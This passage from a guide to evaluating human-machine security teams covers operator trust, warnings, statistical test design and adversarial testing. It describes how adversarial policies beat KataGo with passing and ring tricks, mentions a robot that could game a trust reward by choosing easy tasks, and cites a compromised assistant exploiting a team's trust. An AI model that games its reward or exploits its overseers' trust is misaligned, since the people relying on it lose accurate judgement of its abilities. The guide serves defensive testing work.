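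The trust formula suggests why this helps. An untrained operator starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, and a failure on the first night lowers trust from 0.75 to 0.43. If training adds 27 successes and 3 failures, *a* is 30 and *b* is 10, so trust is still 0.75, but the same failure lowers it only to 0.70. The drawback is that trust also falls more slowly when the intruder finds a weakness that the training didn't cover. Some of the failures in training should therefore come from a colleague who is trying to fool the machine.

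Practice without the machine can also make people better at noticing its failures. In a flight simulation, people who took over engine monitoring from an automatic system for ten minutes were later much better at detecting that system's failures.

Operators also learn about a machine from each other. *TIP* (2023), which models trust in teams of several people and robots, draws on online marketplaces, where buyers can check a seller's reputation before a first deal. At the depot, the day operator's good opinion of the cameras could mislead the night operator, so the handover should include the conditions in which the cameras did well.

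A warning on the screen can serve the same purpose during play. Suppose the log covers 20 clear nights and 10 misty ones, each with a real attempt or a drill. The table shows how trust changes if the operator starts at *a* = 3 and *b* = 1 and either scores each condition separately or pools all the nights.

| Nights | Software right | Reliability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 19 of 20 | 95% | 0.85 |
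| Misty | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0.27 |
| All together | 23 of 30 | 77% | 0.54 |

An operator with a single score has the same moderate trust every night, even in mist, where the software is usually wrong. Separate scores match the software's real performance much more closely. Some evidence suggests that people can use such distinctions. In one detection task that Lee and See describe, the brightness of the display showed how reliable each source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. In other experiments, a fault in one automatic controller didn't reduce people's trust in a similar but independent one.

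Warnings work faster than training because the operator doesn't have to remember the conditions. Like withholding advice, though, they help only with known weaknesses. An intruder may also be able to trigger a warning. If smoke near one camera brings up the message "unreliable in mist", the operator may dismiss a correct alarm from another camera with a clear view. The warning should therefore name the affected camera.

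### Explanation and repair

Explanation adjusts trust less directly than training or warnings do. Lee and See recommend showing intermediate results in a form operators can understand, and simplifying the software if necessary. They distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, which makes it easy for people to judge when to trust it. A simpler program can be the better choice even if it is less accurate.

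In the two-gate example, suppose a complicated program is right 85% of the time, but the operator can't tell when it is wrong and always follows it. A simpler program is right 80% of the time. Because the operator can see how it works, they insist on their own answer on half the nights when only they are right, and wrongly override the program on 5% of the nights when only it is right. The team is then right with probability

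0.80 + 0.14 × 0.5 − 0.24 × 0.05 ≈ 0.86,

slightly better than with the complicated program. The advantage disappears if the explanation merely makes people more willing to agree. Appearance alone can do that: Lee and See cite a study of target detection in which more realistic images increased people's trust and their reliance on the machine's cues. A sharp three-dimensional map of the depot could have the same effect without making the prediction any better.

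Before trying to repair trust after an error, the designer should find out why the machine failed. If the error came from a cracked lens that has since been replaced, the operator has good reason to trust the camera as before. If the software fails in mist, the operator should keep trusting it less in mist. If the intruder caused the failure, trust should stay low wherever the intruder could do it again. Lee and See cite a study by Bisantz and Seong in which sabotage and hardware or software faults affected trust differently, and suggest that some systems should help operators tell the two apart.

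Clearly explaining what caused an error can help restore trust faster. People will use a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand, and they can adapt to a lasting fault once they understand it. An operator who is told only that the problem is solved has nothing to check. A short demonstration under the conditions that caused the error would be more convincing, and would also show whether the fix had worked.

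Trust is harder to repair in a machine teammate than in a decision aid. Prediction software can keep making predictions after the operator has stopped following them, and the screen can show how many were right, so the software can still accumulate its 18 successes. A drone can't accumulate any while it sits on its charger. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason why trust in automatic controllers doesn't fully recover after the controllers improve. Supervised test flights would let a repaired drone build up a new record.

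Guo and Yang propose that a robot could detect an unexpected drop in trust and try to regain it, but they didn't test this. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) uses their formula in a similar proposal, in which a robot considers how much its teammate trusts it when deciding what to do. Such a robot shouldn't get a reward for raising trust, because it could raise it by choosing easy tasks. For example, eighteen patrols along an empty fence would restore the trust estimate to 0.86 without showing that the drone can stop anyone.

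Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Lie* that a compromised assistant can exploit a team's trust. A team therefore still needs to check whether somebody has tampered with the software, even when the assistant has a good record.

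## Testing the team against an opponent who adapts

A team's good record means little if nobody was trying to beat the team. Before the depot relies on its operator and drones, the designer should hire people to play the intruder, pay them each time they touch the fence, and give them enough nights to find out what works.

### Fix the outcome before anyone plays

The main outcome at the depot could be the share of nights on which the fence stays untouched. The designer should write down this outcome and the rules for discarding a game before the first game, because a test produces many numbers and some will look good by chance. If the designer compares two equally good teams on ten independent measures, each at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

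A contest between robot boats shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Pyquaticus*, Crowley, Long and colleagues (2026) had a learned program play three games of capture the flag against a scripted one on the Charles River in Massachusetts. The learned program's boats made 17 tags and the scripted boats made 3, so the learned program was far better by that measure. But captures decide the game, and each side captured five flags. The learned program won one game, lost one and tied one.

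The other measures are still worth recording, because they help explain the result. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, point out that a person or a machine can perform badly even when the team completes its mission. For example, a drone might leave its gate unguarded every night without any harm until an intruder notices. They recommend measuring the person, the machine and the team separately, including what each can do, how they work together and what they achieve. Their framework is a proposal for US defence testers, and they don't report a trial of it.

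The test plan also has to define each measure. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, found that the literature has no agreed set of benchmark measures and that researchers use the same name for different things. "Neglect tolerance", for example, can mean the time a robot works without its operator or the time it stands idle.

### Choose the baselines

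The designer needs at least three other teams to compare with the human-machine team.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The operator alone, with the depot's present equipment | Does the machine help? |
| The drones alone | Does the operator help? |
| The operator and three human drone pilots | Is a machine teammate better than another person? |

RAID's only baseline was the commander with a staff of four. All the teams should get the same time to act and the same information, which the two versions of the gridworld program did not.

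### Pair the games and hide the team

The next step is to play matched pairs of games with the same mission and starting positions, as Ownby and Kott did for RAID. Pairing removes much of the variation between easy and hard scenarios. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the designer needs half as many games as with unmatched scenarios for the same precision.

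But people remember a scenario they have already played. RAID's organisers spaced the two games out. The designer of the depot game could also flip the map, so that the tanks stand beside the south gate in the second game. Half the pairs should start with the human-machine team, so that practice doesn't favour either side.

The attackers shouldn't know which team they face, because they may try harder against a machine or use tricks they have heard about. Interviewing them afterwards, as RAID did, is one way to check whether they could tell. A stricter check is to have them write down a guess after every game and see whether they do better than chance. The operator will know whether the drones are flying themselves, so the score should come from the fence sensors and not from a judge who also knows.

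### Let the opponent learn

Hiding the team makes it harder for the attackers to adapt to it. RAID's insurgent players, for example, had little chance to plan around the software's patterns.

The designer can assign each group of attackers at random to one defending team, identified to them only as "Team 1" or "Team 2". The attackers play against that team for 20 nights and watch a replay after each night. The team's operators may learn too, as they would in service, but its software should change only on a schedule set beforehand. In this invented example, the first team has the better average, but the attackers are figuring out how it defends.

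| | Nights 1–5 | Nights 6–10 | Nights 11–15 | Nights 16–20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 stops | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Team 2 stops | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

If the depot expects determined intruders, the last five nights are the better guide, and the designer should name them as the main outcome in advance. One clever attacker can affect all 20 nights of a group, so those nights are not independent results. The designer needs several groups for each team and should compare the groups' averages.

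After these games, the testers can tell the attackers exactly what they are facing, give them a copy of the software if possible, and have them look for its worst weakness.

### How many games are enough

Over nine pairs of games in the second RAID experiment, the commander averaged 75.5 points with the software and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott give a standard deviation of 10 points and a statistical significance of 81%. They don't define either figure further, but we can check what they probably mean.

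Assume that 10 is the standard deviation of the nine paired differences. The standard error of the average difference is then 10/√9 ≈ 3.33, and the test statistic is

*t* = 3.2/3.33 ≈ 0.96.

If the software and the staff were equally good, *t* would fall below 0.96 in about 82% of such experiments, based on a *t* distribution with eight degrees of freedom. That is close to the reported 81%, which supports the assumption. If 10 were instead the standard deviation of single scores and the analysis ignored the pairing, the figure would be about 75%.

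The 81% is therefore probably a one-sided confidence level, well short of the usual 95%. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −4.5 to 10.9 points, so the software could have been much better than the staff or somewhat worse. The software won 11 of 18 pairs over the two experiments, but this is also weak evidence that it was better, since a fair coin tossed 18 times gives at least 11 heads 24% of the time.

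How many pairs would it take to detect a true difference of 3.2 points? A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of about 1.96 standard errors. To get past that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. With *n* pairs, the standard error is 10/√*n*, so

3.2 = 2.80 × 10/√*n*, which gives *n* = (28/3.2)² ≈ 77.

A small correction for estimating the standard deviation brings this to about 80 pairs. Nine pairs would detect such a difference only about 14% of the time. Each RAID game lasted about two hours, so 80 pairs of two games each would take about 320 hours of play. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent, so the designer needs more pairs if the same few commanders and insurgents play most of the games.

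Ten pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so the designer should first ask the depot's owner how small a difference would still matter. If the software only has to match a staff that the depot can't afford, the owner should say beforehand how much worse it may be. Nine pairs could then be useful, because if the owner would accept a loss of up to 5 points, the interval from −4.5 to 10.9 just about rules out a larger loss.

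### Misleading tests

A task can be so easy that an aid could barely improve the result. The gridworld players, for example, already succeeded in 96.7% of games without predictions. An aid that prevented half of their failures would raise the rate only to about 98.4%, and detecting that improvement would take about 1,400 games per condition. If players succeeded half the time without help, the designer could detect an aid that halved their failures with fewer than 60 games per condition. A short pilot study is enough to find the right difficulty, for example by making the intruder faster until the operator alone stops about half the attempts.

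There were also only four gridworld players. Playing more games doesn't make up for having few people, because one person's games resemble each other. Suppose four people play 100 games each, and the correlation between results from the same person is 0.1. The 400 games then carry about as much information as 37 games played by 37 different people (400/(1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 37).

A team can do very well against a scripted opponent by learning how the script behaves. Crowley and colleagues' program learned by imitating people in 50 games against scripted boats. The people had noticed that the script attacks aggressively, so they lured both of its boats forward and used one of their own boats to trap them while the other went for the flag. The program copied this and won 99 of 100 simulated games. The script never kept a boat at home, and the plan might have failed against an opponent who did.

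Satisfaction is easier to measure than performance, and evaluators can easily end up measuring it instead. As the Maryland rehearsal tool shows, operators can find an aid useful even when there is no clear evidence that it helps them. A designer should report both results and base the decision on performance.

The last problem is that a test can leave out difficulties the aid will face in service. In RAID's first phase, both sides had full information, and the organisers paused the battle every 15 minutes to give the commander new predictions. The depot's intruder hides and doesn't wait while the software calculates, so at least some of the test games should include blind spots, late reports and a dead radio link.

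### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

Strong average play doesn't protect a machine from an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play. The attacking program learned by playing against KataGo instead:

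1. The attacker played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions.
2. When planning a move, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict the reply.
3. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched further ahead.

The first attacker got KataGo, playing without any search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained the attacker again. The new attacker instead got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training took less than 14% of the computing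 power used to train KataGo.

The attackers beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. A ranking by strength can't represent this circle, so a test against ever stronger ordinary opponents would probably have missed the weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first added examples of the ring trick to KataGo's training. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation of the trick. That further training used 8% as much computing power as the defence.

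The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The resulting program resisted all the earlier attackers well, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. This attacker did worse when the defender searched further ahead, so the defence gave some protection. For the third defence, the researchers built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too.

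These attackers could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked. Few intruders could do that with the depot's software unless it was on sale. But keeping the software secret wouldn't be a complete defence, because the ring trick also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played, and human experts could copy it without a computer.

A designer should judge a fix by how well it works against attackers who have had time to respond to it. The same attackers won't be enough to test every design. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), researchers ran 432 versions of an attacker against six defended programs, and the most effective versions against one defence were mostly not the most effective against another. People can easily learn to defend against the ring trick, according to Tseng and colleagues, so a human operator might catch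 some mistakes that a much stronger machine misses. The designer could test this by giving the operator a veto and having the attackers use a trick known to fool the software.

### Testbeds with human players

A designer can start from an existing game. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, asked 11 researchers what a testbed for human-AI teams should include. Their main finding was that some of the researchers thought suitable open-source testbeds already existed. If so, finding skilled opponents may be harder than finding software.

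CREW, an open-source platform from Duke University, includes a game of hide-and-seek in which people and AI programs can play on either side. The platform can run many sessions in parallel and record players' eye movements and brain activity. In *CREW*, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) tested 50 participants within a week, each in a 40-minute session. They write that most earlier studies of human-AI teams had fewer than ten participants. Many of the experiments on advice and Hanabi had far more, so the claim probably applies best to their own speciality, people training a machine in real time.

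The 50 participants each spent ten minutes rating the moves of an AI seeker while it learned to catch a scripted hider; they didn't play hide-and-seek themselves. Seekers trained with these ratings did about as well as seekers trained without a person. The study shows that the platform can handle a large experiment, but it didn't test how a mixed team does against people. To test that, a designer would have to use the multiplayer version and have people play the hiders.

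In Project Aquaticus, two people in motorised kayaks and two robot boats play capture the flag against a similar team. The project began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015, according to West Point's *Project Aquaticus* page, and moved to West Point in 2019. It aims to study trust, mental workload and robot autonomy together. MIT gives the size of the field as 160 by 80 metres and describes the robots as equal teammates. Novitzky, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) explain in *Integrating a Multi-Modal Interface in an On-Water Human-Robot Teaming Testbed* that players mostly direct their robots by voice.

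The games have exposed problems that the score alone would not show. A tagged boat must return to its own flag before it can play again. *Wait, I'm tagged?!* (Franck, Chewar and colleagues, 2020) reports that players often didn't notice that a robot had been tagged. They ordered it to defend, which interrupted its return, and the robot then circled the flag trying to tag opponents, but none of its tags counted. The robot obeyed an order that would have been sensible for an untagged boat, much like the south drone in the false-report example.

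Franck and colleagues proposed showing each robot's status in the player's field of view. To test the display, they would start a player in a game with a robot already tagged and time how long the player takes to notice. They expected the display to help but hadn't yet run the experiment. A depot designer could run the same test with a drone whose camera is blocked.

Games on the water need many staff and boats, and the organisers can hold them only in summer. The project therefore also has a virtual-reality version, which people can play all year.

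### From the simulator to the field

Results from a simulator may not hold outdoors. Crowley and colleagues' program won 99 of 100 simulated games, but then only one of three on the river against the same scripted opponent. If its chance of winning had still been 99%, it would have won at most one game only about 3 times in 10,000. Three games are therefore enough to show that something had changed, but too few to give a precise estimate of the new win rate, which could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

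The researchers attribute the change partly to the current, which sometimes pushed the learned program's boats over the boundary. A boat that crosses it counts as tagged and has to go home. In the simulator, the boundary was a wall that boats bounced off, so the program never learned to keep its distance. The simulated boats also handled differently from the real ones. The researchers have since removed the walls and improved the model of the boats, and they plan to add currents.

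The general tactics, however, carried over to the river, where the program still lured its opponents forward and trapped them. A simulator can therefore be good enough for choosing a tactic even if it is too inaccurate to predict how often the tactic will win.

An earlier field competition supports the same conclusion. In October 2023, six teams of researchers entered programs that played capture-the-flag with robot boats, two on each side, with no human players. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) reports that rule-based programs scored an average of 8 points a game, a simple default program scored 5, and programs trained by reinforcement learning scored less than 1. The learned programs mostly guarded their own flag or stayed near the edges, where wind and waves pushed several boats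 out of bounds.

The comparison of the two methods was imperfect because a change of location had caused configuration problems for the learned programs, and the rule-based team improved its strategy during the first few days of play. But a depot should expect opponents to revise their plans overnight, so the rule-based team's changes were realistic.

One of the rule-based entries also had a plan to exploit a safety rule that made any boat that left the field return slowly. If an opponent tried to dodge the entry's defender, the plan was to force the opponent's boat over the boundary and go for the flag while that boat was slow. An intruder could exploit a drone's collision avoidance in the same way, and testing in a simulator that leaves out the safety software would never expose this weakness.

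The designer should therefore move outdoors in stages. Crowley and colleagues first connected their program to a simulation of the boats' own control software, which let them find communication faults before testing on the river. At the depot, the next stage would be to use real drones at the fence, with a colleague acting as the intruder and guards standing by. A few tests in drizzle and at dusk would be more informative than many in good weather.

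### Results that should stop a deployment

Any one of these results is a reason to send the team back to an earlier design step, however good its average is:

- In some condition the intruder can choose, such as mist or a jammed link, the team stops fewer intruders than the operator does without the machine.
- The team's success rate is still falling on the attackers' last nights.
- The attackers have found a trick that works on most nights, and the only evidence for the fix is that the original trick no longer works.
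- The attackers can make a drone stop or leave its post by triggering a safety rule.
- The team's advantage disappears when the cameras miss things, reports arrive late or the game moves outdoors.
- The confidence interval still includes a loss that the owner said beforehand would be unacceptable.
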